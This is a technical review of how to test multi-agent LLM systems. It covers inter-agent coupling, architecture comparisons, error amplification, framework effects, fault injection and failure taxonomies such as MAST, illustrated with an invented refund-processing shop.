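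The relevant combinations may also change with the model. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined an output format, a persona and urgent language in prompts for programming tasks. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the tasks with none of the three. For one combination, adding up the separate effects predicted 85.4%, but the model solved only 73.2%. The GPT-4.1 models showed no systematic shortfall. These models are now old, and the calculation doesn't separate interactions between two factors from those among three, so it doesn't show that pairwise tests would miss the problem. The results suggest that testers should repeat combination tests when they replace a model, although Wan and Wang's results show that earlier models' failures can help them decide where to start.

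### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the way parts interact makes serious accidents inevitable in some systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that these systems have two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that components affect one another in ways operators can't understand as events unfold. *Tight coupling* means that a disturbance in one part quickly affects others, with little slack for anyone to intervene.

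Perrow's idea of coupling includes time. If the refund system holds each payment until staff review it the next morning, it is more loosely coupled in his sense than if it paid immediately, even if the agents influence each other just as strongly.

The theory also explains how a safeguard can add new ways to fail. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and increased the confusion. Suppose the shop adds an agent that blocks duplicate payments. The checking agent asks the payments tool to send $40, the call times out before any money is sent, and the checking agent tries again. The new agent treats the second call as a duplicate and blocks it, so the customer receives nothing even though both agents followed their instructions. If the new agent also comes in three versions, the number of configurations rises from 81 to 243.

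In Perrow's theory, as Williams and Yampolskiy present it, centralising control reduces complexity but tightens coupling, and decentralising does the reverse, so centralising doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

High-reliability theory, the main rival account, studies organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. It attributes their record to practices such as putting safety first, training constantly, building in redundancy and letting people close to the work make decisions. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI systems in high-risk applications must together function as a high-reliability organisation.

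Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues reconcile the two theories by considering time. An accident may be certain eventually but take longer than the system will operate, in which case "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". How long it takes depends on the volume of work. A harmful interaction that occurs once in a million requests would appear about every three years in a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day, but every ten days in a company that handles 100,000. The risk can also grow as daily practice drifts from written procedure. For example, staff who approve large refunds might stop reading the cases after a year without mistakes.

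Another objection is that the theory doesn't explain every major disaster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow attributed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to serious managerial failures, not to the technology. The theory's variables are also hard to measure, in part because interactive complexity has no agreed unit. An analyst who knows that a plant had an accident may judge it more complex than they would have before the accident. Without a scale fixed in advance, it's difficult to test whether complex, tightly coupled systems fail more often.

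Researchers have nevertheless applied the theory to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes Maas's argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents, partly because they are complex and opaque and interact quickly. One suggested response is to restrict their autonomy and speed. Maas's argument relies on properties that AI systems share with other systems prone to normal accidents, and it doesn't establish an accident rate.

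Engineers can address this concern without measuring complexity. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies systems safety to AI. In this approach, engineers first identify hazards, the states that precede a loss, and then design the system to avoid or recover from them. One hazard for the shop is sending the payments tool another refund request for an order the shop has already refunded. A tool that allows only one full refund per order controls this hazard, whichever interaction caused it.

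### Measuring coupling between agents

A dependency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every component. A mark in the policy-lookup row and the decision column means a change to the policy-lookup agent can alter what the decision agent does. The refund system has five components, so its matrix has 20 cells to fill in (5 × 4, leaving out each component's effect on itself). Engineers who fill them in from a diagram of messages may overlook dependencies that pass through shared memory.

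They can fill in the cells more reliably by changing one component and measuring the others. Suppose the shop rewords the policy summaries for 100 old requests without changing their meaning, and 12 decisions change. If 4 decisions change when the decision agent receives the original summaries again, the rewording accounts for a net change of about 8. Without this comparison, ordinary variation between runs would look like coupling.

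*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) uses this approach to measure how much one agent's opinion affects another's. The researcher shows an agent a neighbour's opinion as a number from 0 to 100, varies that number, and records the agent's updated opinion each time. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's answers against the neighbour's opinion. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and a gain of 1 means it adopts the neighbour's view completely. DeepSeek's model had the highest gain (0.43), and Claude had the lowest (0.15).

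The gain changed with the setting. When five neighbours instead of one stated an opinion, Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42. When one neighbour gave a prose argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27.

Yang then ran discussions among six agents. DeepSeek's agents kept their different opinions despite having the highest gain in pairs, while the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, which had the lowest gains, converged. A separate measurement of how an agent responds to a group arguing in prose predicted the outcome much better. Across 16 models, susceptibility to the group had a correlation of −0.70 with the differences that remained. This preprint studied opinions rather than refund decisions, but its results are a reason not to rely on a dependency matrix made only from pairs, because agents may influence each other differently in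 the complete system.

Other recent attempts also find that coupling depends on the arrangement:

- *ValueFlow* (2026) measures how a target agent responds when some of the five agents before it express an extreme version of a value.
- *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) and *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) measure whether communication makes agents' outputs more alike. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, the outputs became more alike in groups of five but less alike in groups of three.
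- *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) compares the influence of peers that an agent can observe with that of peers it can't. Agents moved towards observed peers in five games that reward imitation, but away from them in a game that rewards avoiding the crowd.

A single score for a system's coupling would hide such changes in direction.

### Evidence on testing effort

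The calculated numbers of links, paths and configurations show how many cases exist, but not how many tests a team needs to find the faults that matter. Yang and the other researchers measure how strongly agents affect each other, but not how much testing this requires. None of these studies varies the number of interfaces or the strength of coupling and records the resulting evaluation effort.

The closest evidence comes from Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, who examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agent systems. They sampled 700 points where the harness chooses what to do based on information from a model's output. The tests exercised every possible outcome at 26% of these points and did not reach half of them at all. They covered every outcome at 38% of the points that handle tool calls, compared with 14% of those that control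 how agents are orchestrated. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow explicit schemas, while orchestration depends on what happened earlier in the run.

In their data, tests ran an average of 49% of the lines of harness code that depend on model output in the five single-agent systems, and 39% in the five multi-agent ones. But coverage ranged from 27% to 93% among the single-agent systems and from 5% to 68% among the multi-agent ones, and the systems differ in size and purpose, so this doesn't show that additional agents caused the lower coverage. Coverage also reflects how much testing developers did, which may differ from how much the systems needed.

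Kimi Code, a coding agent, has the highest figure, 93%. Its developers built reusable test tools, including fake models that produce valid sequences of messages, so they don't have to construct each situation from scratch. OpenClaw's tests also use many substitutes for real components, but they are less organised and ran only 57% of such lines. The effort needed to test an interface therefore probably depends on the available tools as well as the interface itself.

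### Designs that need fewer tests

Removing a link also removes the paths that pass through it. If the refund system allows only one return from the checking agent, the number of decision histories falls from 120 to 12. But a case that is still wrong after the second decision then has to go to a staff member.

Typed messages limit what testers have to vary. If the intake form allows only five reasons for a refund, a test set can include all five, whereas a free-text field has no complete list of possible inputs. Xiong and colleagues report results that fit this explanation, although they didn't run an experiment that added schemas to the same system. Testers still need cases in which every field has the right type but the meaning is wrong.

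Isolating agents from one another can reduce testing because the numbers of combinations are added instead of multiplied. Suppose the versions of the intake and policy-lookup agents affect the other two agents only through measured properties of the form and summary, such as whether the summary is correct, has a visible gap or fluently describes the wrong rule. The shop can then test the nine combinations of the first two agents separately from the nine combinations of the other two. That makes 18 combinations instead of 81, though the second nine must each be tested with every kind of form and summary. If the shop overlooks a property that affects the decision, the two sets of results won't predict how the whole system behaves.

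A strict rule at the payments tool can replace many tests of the agents' timing. If the tool never pays more than one full refund for an order, all six sequences of reading and writing the case file end with a single $40 payment. Testers still have to send the tool two requests at the same time to check that it enforces the rule.

Fixing the version of every component leaves only one of the 81 configurations in use at a time. If the shop starts with version 1 of each agent and updates one agent at a time until all four reach version 3, it makes eight updates and uses nine configurations. Testing each of them before use takes 270 runs. The shop doesn't need to test the other 72 configurations because it never uses them.

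The fixed versions have to include the models. *AgentAssay* (2026) warns that the same agent can behave very differently on another model, for example because models differ in how they call tools. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, the shop is running a configuration it has never tested.

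## How much does the architecture change results and errors?

The effect of an architecture depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. A centralized team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, while an independent team scored 70.0% lower on planning. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average difference from a single agent was −0.3%.

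### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each of which was one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. They ran nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. They ran only eight models on the other two benchmarks, for another 80, because Anthropic had withdrawn one of its models by then. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

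| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralized (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| WorkBench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralized (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralized (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |
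| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent (+1.7%) | Centralized (−19.2%) |

The changes are percentages of the single agent's result. The 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points, and the 70.0% loss in planning is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change is −0.3%, but the standard deviation is 37.5%, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

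Some of the results are also imprecise. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each configuration, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. GPT-5 solved 30% of the command-line tasks alone and 50% in a hybrid team, a difference of four tasks. The averages across models are more reliable than comparisons for a single model.

It is less clear whether the arrangements had equal resources. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, compared with 11.4 for an independent team, 26.1 for a decentralized one, 27.7 for a centralized one and 44.3 for a hybrid. Kim and colleagues report these increases, which range from 58% to 515%, as coordination overhead. They also state that they matched the total number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But in their results the single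 agent and the hybrid team succeed about equally often, while the single agent has five times as many successes per token, which would be impossible if both used the same number of tokens. The iteration limits they list also differ, with ten for the single agent, up to 27 for three agents in a debate and up to 45 for the workers in a centralized team. Any extra computation would have favoured the teams, which still had no advantage on average.

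### Why a team helps on one task and hurts on another

Traces from the finance and planning benchmarks suggest an explanation. A financial question often splits into parts that agents can research separately: one reads the news and regulations, another reads company filings, and a third assesses operations. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe and the inventory to two separate agents, but looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

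Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, illustrates the trade-off between using one agent and several with two invented examples. In the first, a software repair has three steps that each depend on the one before and use 100 tokens each. A single agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents use 390, because each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the receiver to work out what the message omitted. In the second, a supplier assessment has three separate parts that take eight minutes each. One agent needs 24 minutes, while three agents working in parallel need ten, including two minutes for an orchestrator to assign the work and combine the answers. The examples measure token use and time, not accuracy, but a handoff that omits something can also cause a wrong answer.

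The refund system resembles the software repair in that each agent needs the previous one's output, so little of the work can happen in parallel. Banu advises keeping such tasks in one agent unless a handoff adds a new capability, source of information or level of trust. The checking agent could meet this condition if it alone can call the payments tool, because the agent that reads customers' messages then cannot send money. Separate agents for intake and policy lookup are harder to justify without testing a single agent that does both.

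Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room for improvement. The results for finance, planning and software repair fit this pattern. But a decentralized team did slightly better than the single agent on WorkBench, where the single agent already solved 63% of the tasks, and a centralized team did worse on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent solved 34%.

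The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They fitted a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to success when the others are held fixed, and they call saturation its most robust result. But the coefficient that survives their strictest check is the one for the single agent's score, which shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams. Saturation depends on a different coefficient, which measures how the single agent's score changes the effect of adding agents. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, rises from 0.004 in the ordinary analysis to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The 45% figure also depends on a coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

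The regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to, and Kim and colleagues report that it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of them. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For each, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best on BrowseComp-Plus and solve 56% of the tasks. The hybrid teams solved between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did better with each model. A developer could use the regression to choose which arrangements to test first, but would still need to test them.

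### Two measures of error amplification

The same paper gives an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized ones. A factor of 17.2 does not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often (100 ÷ 53.4).

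The figures come from a trace-level measure, for which Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They also report a task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, of about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows that ratio calculated from the paper's average success rates, which gives slightly lower values.

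| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The independent team is last on both measures, but by very different margins. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues classify 0% of the errors in independent teams as coordination failures, since these agents exchange nothing, yet independent teams score highest on a measure of the work that such failures cause.

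In the regression, trace-level amplification has no significant effect on success, either by itself (p = 0.658) or in interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's score is significant (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested. These results don't show that spreading errors are harmless, because Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement one amplification value and used it for all six benchmarks. With only five distinct values, the regression can hardly separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements, such as their overhead.

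Banu derives a limit on the ratio of failure probabilities from a simple model. Suppose *n* agents each handle one part of a task and make an error with probability *p*. If nobody checks their work, the result fails whenever at least one part contains an error. When the errors are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*

Amplification is the system's failure rate divided by *p*, one agent's chance of an error, and it can't exceed *n*, the number of agents. If an orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, each agent's chance of an uncaught error is *p*(1 − *d*), and the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). For three agents that each err 10% of the time, the unchecked result fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. If an orchestrator catches half the errors, the result fails about 14.3% of the time and the amplification falls to 1.43.

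Under these assumptions, an amplification of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but the independent teams had three. This limit comes from adding the agents' failure rates, so it holds however their errors overlap. It assumes that the agents' own errors cause the failures, so faults in the step that combines their answers could raise the ratio above the limit.

The model also doesn't show that dividing a task causes more errors, because it compares a team that does three parts with an agent that does one. A single agent that did all three parts, with the same 10% chance of an error in each, would also fail 27.1% of the time.

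Banu treats the 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of a team's error rate to a single agent's, but cautions that they are averages over varied tasks and can't be used in the formula. The current version of Kim and colleagues' paper uses that ratio only for the task-level measure. Anyone citing an amplification figure should therefore say which measure it comes from.

### Frameworks and harnesses

Two systems with the same model and nominal architecture can perform differently because of the software that connects their parts. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies much of the harness. *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) introduces MAFBench, a set of tests that keeps the model fixed and varies the framework or one of its mechanisms.

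In the first test, GPT-4o-mini answered "What is 2+2?" 50 times through each of seven frameworks. The fastest framework took 1.3 times as long as a direct call to the model, and the slowest, Concordia, took 117 times as long. Concordia is designed for social simulations and passes every action through a simulated environment, so its result is a poor guide to ordinary customer service. The trivial question also makes the overhead look large, because the model needs very little time to answer it.

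For memory, Orogat and colleagues tested how well agents recalled facts, learned during a session, understood long texts and discarded outdated information. Overall scores ranged from 6.1% to 23.8% with the same model. Part of this range came from how much recent history the agent kept. OpenAI's toolkit scored 6.1% when it kept 50 tokens and 20.6% when it kept 8,192. If a comparison uses each framework's default settings, a gap that a developer can remove by changing one number could therefore look like a difference between the frameworks themselves.

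The planning tests covered 21 combinations of seven models and three sets of questions. The CrewAI framework requires the model to write its plan in a fixed format before it answers, which lowered accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations compared with no plan. For Qwen-7B, a small model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 13.0% to 3.4%, and 84.7% of its attempts failed because the plan was in the wrong format. GPT-4.1 made no formatting errors, but its accuracy on harder mathematics still fell from 86% to 60%, so formatting errors can't be the only cause.

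In tests by Orogat and colleagues, free-text plans lowered accuracy in 14 of the 21 combinations, although some of the losses were tiny. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on school mathematics with a free-text plan (78.2%) than with a fixed one (80.7%). These results give limited support to their recommendation to let models plan in free text, which they report keeps or improves accuracy in most settings. The results are also a reason to test whether a required format changes the refund system's decisions, even if every message passes the schema.

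They also tested groups of 4 to 100 agents that could send messages only along certain links. They simulated these networks instead of running the frameworks, and used a fully connected network to represent a star. Agents consistently reached full agreement only in the fully connected network. But when 100 agents had to form pairs, that network scored 0.42, compared with 0.68 for two sparser networks. Since agents in a true star communicate only through the centre, the results can't show how well one orchestrator would manage 100 agents.

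The harness can also distort comparisons between models, even when each works as a single agent. Suppose the organisers of a benchmark test the same model with two harnesses. It scores 60% with the standard harness they use for every provider and 90% with one that uses context-management features from the model's maker, so a 30-point difference can arise without any change in the model.

If the other models also used the standard harness, the 60% score is the one to compare with theirs. A customer who will use the maker's features may care more about the 90% score. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, so an evaluator who compared one company's model in the standard harness with another's in a specialised one could mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models.

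### What an orchestrator adds

The four team arrangements in Kim and colleagues' study differ in whether they have an orchestrator and whether the other agents message each other directly. Comparing their average success rates shows what each feature adds.

| | No direct messages | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|
| **No orchestrator** | 37.0% (independent) | 47.7% (decentralized) |
| **Orchestrator** | 46.3% (centralized) | 45.2% (hybrid) |

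Adding an orchestrator to an independent team raised success by 9.3 points, and adding direct messages raised it by 10.7. Adding both gave no further benefit. But the independent team is a low baseline because its aggregator joined the answers without comparing them. Any step that compares answers, such as a vote, might produce some of the orchestrator's gain.

The error records are consistent with a benefit from checking. Agents in independent teams failed to use earlier information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. But coordination also introduces errors, such as agents misunderstanding their assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrids, which have more links and more complicated rules for using them. The centralized team's average success was also no higher than the single agent's,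 so checking seems to have done little more than offset the losses from dividing the work.

An orchestrator is also a single point of failure. Suppose a centralized refund system receives the message about the cracked kettle, and the orchestrator misreads it as a request to return an unwanted gift. It asks one agent for the order details and another for the rule on unwanted gifts. Both answer correctly and their answers are consistent, so nothing in them reveals the mistake. In an independent team, each agent reads the customer's message, so one agent's misreading would produce a disagreement that someone could notice.

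Kim and colleagues tested how much the orchestrator's ability matters by combining stronger and weaker models from the same company. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 directing the weaker GPT-5 nano solved 19% of the tasks, while GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 solved 21%. The same comparison gave 37% and 42% for two Claude models, and 18% and 23% for two Gemini models. The stronger model was more useful as a worker in all three pairs, but with 100 tasks each, differences of two to five points could be due to chance. The orchestrator's ability could also matter more in other systems, such as one where it approves payments, because this test involves searching for information, where the workers do most of the difficult work.

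### Planting errors to see how far they spread

A failure rate depends on how often errors arise and how often they reach the final result. Kim et al. and Orogat et al. recorded errors that occurred on their own. In fault injection, researchers separate these two rates by planting a known error at a chosen point and recording what follows.

In the refund system, testers could change the amount on 100 intake forms from $40 to $400. If the checking agent sees only the form and the policy summary, it will probably approve most of these refunds, because $400 looks correct. If it can also read the original order, it can find the discrepancy. Testers should also run the same 100 forms without the error, since a checking agent that rejected everything would catch every planted error but also block every valid refund.

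To compare architectures, testers need to plant errors at each place where an error can start. The invented figures below compare three independent agents with three agents under an orchestrator.

| Where the error starts | How often it arises | Share that reaches the customer | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team: any of three agents | 5% for each agent | 60% | 9% |
| Centralized team: any of three workers | 5% for each worker | 20% | 3% |
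| Centralized team: the orchestrator | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The centralized team fails on about 3.9% of requests and the independent team on about 9%. Adding the rates slightly overstates both totals, because some requests contain two errors. If the orchestrator instead makes errors on 10% of requests, the centralized team fails on about 12%, which is worse than the independent team. The two teams fail equally often when the orchestrator's error rate is about 6.7%. A test that planted errors only in the workers would miss this and always favour the centralized team.

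Planted errors can fill in only the column for how many errors reach the customer. How often each kind of error occurs has to be measured in ordinary runs. The planted errors should also resemble natural ones, because a checking agent may notice an obvious error like a $400 kettle but miss a $44 refund that wrongly includes postage.

### Designing a fair comparison

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its four-agent chain is better than a single agent. It should test both versions with the same model, tools, refund rules and requests, and hide which version produced each result from the person or program grading it. If the chain uses a newer model, the shop can't tell whether the model or the architecture made the difference.

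The two versions should also have the same budget. If the chain costs 12 cents per request and the single agent costs 3, the shop could spend the other 9 cents on having the single agent reread the rules and check its decision. Otherwise, a gain from extra computation could look like a gain from the chain's structure. The shop may also want to compare them at 3 cents each, because an arrangement that is better with a large budget may be worse with a small one.

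Prompts are harder to match. Kim and colleagues kept them identical, which prevents a better prompt from deciding the result, but they acknowledge that tuning the prompts for each architecture might change the result. The effect of a prompt can be large. In MAFBench's test of classifying Yelp reviews, telling the model that it was a data scientist or an engineer made almost no difference to its score of about 42 out of 100, but giving it an expert's instructions for the task raised the score to at least 96. If the chain's developers had written instructions like these and the other team had not, the chain's advantage would have little to do with having four agents. The shop can give each version the same tuning time on one set of requests, then compare them on another set that neither team has seen.

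To find out why one version is better, the shop should change one feature at a time. It could test two versions between the single agent and the full chain, one that adds a separate checking agent to the single agent and one that removes the checking agent from the chain. If the single agent with a checker does as well as the full chain, the other two handoffs add cost without improving the decisions.

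Running both versions on the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because difficult requests affect both. Suppose that out of 200 requests, the chain alone is right on 12 and the single agent alone is right on 6. The chain leads by three points, but that lead depends on only 18 requests, and some of those results may change on a second run. The shop should read those 18 cases, since the count treats all errors alike. If the chain's 6 errors include a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, and the single agent's 12 are valid requests that it passed to staff, the shop may prefer the single agent despite its lower score.

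## What goes wrong between components, and how can interfaces be tested?

When work passes between components, a condition can get lost, an agent can ignore what it receives, and a checker can approve the wrong thing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) catalogues such faults in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes that many later studies apply or extend.

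### The MAST study

Human experts read 150 traces from multi-agent systems and noted each way in which a run went wrong. They refined these notes into 14 modes in three groups. To find out whether the definitions were clear, three annotators labelled the same 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree on 50% of labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. This is strong agreement, though 15 traces is a small sample. A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

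| Group | Number of modes | Examples | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 5 | An agent ignores part of the task, repeats a step or doesn't recognise when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 6 | An agent withholds information, ignores another agent's message or acts against its own reasoning | 32.3% |
| Task verification | 3 | The system stops too early, skips a check or approves a wrong result | 23.5% |

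Withheld information makes up about 1% of the labels, and ignored messages about 2%. These figures may be low partly because omissions are hard to notice. A reader has to know what the sender knew to see that a message left something out.

The shares describe systems that ran mostly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. The shares also changed between versions of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from an earlier version.

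Cemri and colleagues also redesigned one of the systems, ChatDev, which simulates a software company. It originally solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Better prompts raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a new arrangement of the agents raised it to 13 (40.6%). Design therefore seems to matter even when the model stays the same, but the gains were only three and five tasks, and the best version still failed on 19. On HumanEval, an easier set of short programming problems, the changes made almost no difference.

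### Later counts

Failure counts from one system are a poor guide to failures in another. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failures of three systems by hand. Incorrect code caused 48% of failures in one system and 46% in another, but none in the third, where the most common failure was missing a critical trace (53%).

Newer studies also find many failures that MAST doesn't include. *MAADBench* (2026) added categories for individual agents' reasoning errors and for failures caused by an earlier failure, and these two were the most common for all five models it tested. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) listed 65 failure types, drawn from research papers and from fault reports that developers posted on GitHub. By its own mapping, 63% of the GitHub cases are of types that have no MAST counterpart, although MAST makes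 finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

Even the frequency of a single failure mode depends on how agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that could consult a stronger model. On software repairs, agents notably failed by ignoring advice when something outside the agent decided when to consult the stronger model, but this failure was much less common on the other benchmark. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) therefore derives a separate list of failure modes from each system's own traces. This method produced 13 role-specific modes for one multi-agent system and none for a simpler pair of solver and verifier.

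The best recent evidence on interfaces comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents and tools, and worked for a different person or organisation. When agents delegated work, they frequently dropped or changed conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Lead agents often submitted a result before the others had replied, especially in larger teams. No agent in any trace went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The researchers designed their scenarios to diagnose failures at the boundaries between agents, so the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

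### What a failure label leaves out

A MAST label describes what is visible in a finished trace, which may be far from where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a Claude model to annotate 95 failed runs with their MAST modes and the origin of the error. Each common mode covered between 4 and 11 origins, classified by the stage of the run and the kind of information affected.

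For example, 44 runs received the label "incorrect verification". The error began with a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A better checker would have to examine something different in each case, such as the source of a claim or whether the team was working on the task the user had set. But a single model also identified these origins from finished traces. In 88 of all the runs studied, people had separately marked the step they considered decisive, and the model placed the origin within one step of it in 52. Human annotators had not yet repeated the model's classification of the origins. To establish a cause, someone would have to change the suspected step and run the system again.

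Cemri and colleagues found that labelled faults also occur in successful runs. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for errors that didn't by themselves decide the outcome, and found at least one in 54.3% of 258 successful traces and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones. An error in a failed run may therefore be unrelated to the failure.

Many of these errors do no lasting damage. Of the 3,044 that the model found, the agent responsible corrected 20.3% and worked around another 14.3%. An orchestrator redirected the work in 9.8% of cases, but another agent repaired the error in only 1.4%. About 18% remained uncorrected and affected later work, and most of the rest were trivial. These uncorrected errors made up a slightly larger share of the errors in successful runs (23%) than in failed ones (17%), so an error that affects later work does not necessarily cause a failure.

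### A condition lost in a handoff

Suppose that under the shop's full rule, damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days of delivery unless the shop has already sent a replacement. A customer's $40 kettle arrived cracked ten days ago, and the shop sent a new one. The customer now asks for a refund as well.

| Interface | What crosses it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent to policy-lookup agent | A form with the order number, the item, $40, the delivery date and "arrived damaged" | The form has no field for replacements |
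| Policy-lookup agent to decision agent | The form, and a summary: "Damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery" | The exception is missing |
| Decision agent to checking agent | "Approve $40: damaged goods, within 30 days" | The decision follows from an incomplete summary |
| Checking agent to payments tool | The order number and $40 | The customer keeps both the kettle and the money |

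Every message is well formed, the payments tool reports success, and the trace contains no errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that taxonomies such as MAST don't cover failures that leave no crash, error or failed task. The shop might not discover this failure until it compares refunds with replacements at the end of the month.

A reader who knows the full rule could label the failure as withheld information by the policy-lookup agent or incorrect verification by the checking agent. Neither label shows what to repair. The search tool may have returned only the first half of the rule, the prompt may ask for a one-sentence summary, or the policy-lookup agent may have treated the exception as irrelevant because the form didn't mention a replacement.

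*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting system whose agents worked in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

### Schema and contract checks

A schema check examines the form of a message. For the refund system, it could assert:

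> The decision is "approve", "refuse" or "offer part", and the amount is a number of dollars with no more than two decimal places.

This catches missing fields and an amount written as "forty", but it allows a $400 refund for the kettle. A contract check also compares the message with other information:

> The amount is no more than the price in the order record, minus any earlier refunds on that order.

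Software can check both on every request without using a model, and it gives the same answer each time. But the refund for the replaced kettle passes both, because $40 is a permitted amount. The shop could add a contract that blocks refunds on orders with a replacement, but someone would first have to identify that exception and write it as code, then do the same for every other exception in the rules.

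*Maat* (2026) applies such checks at handoffs between agents, verifying that required fields are present and that names and numbers remain consistent from one handoff to the next. In the refund system, a consistency check would catch a checking agent that pays the wrong order, but not an intake agent that chose the wrong order, because every later message would repeat the same number. *Maat* conceptually maps its checks to several MAST modes, but doesn't claim to solve all of them.

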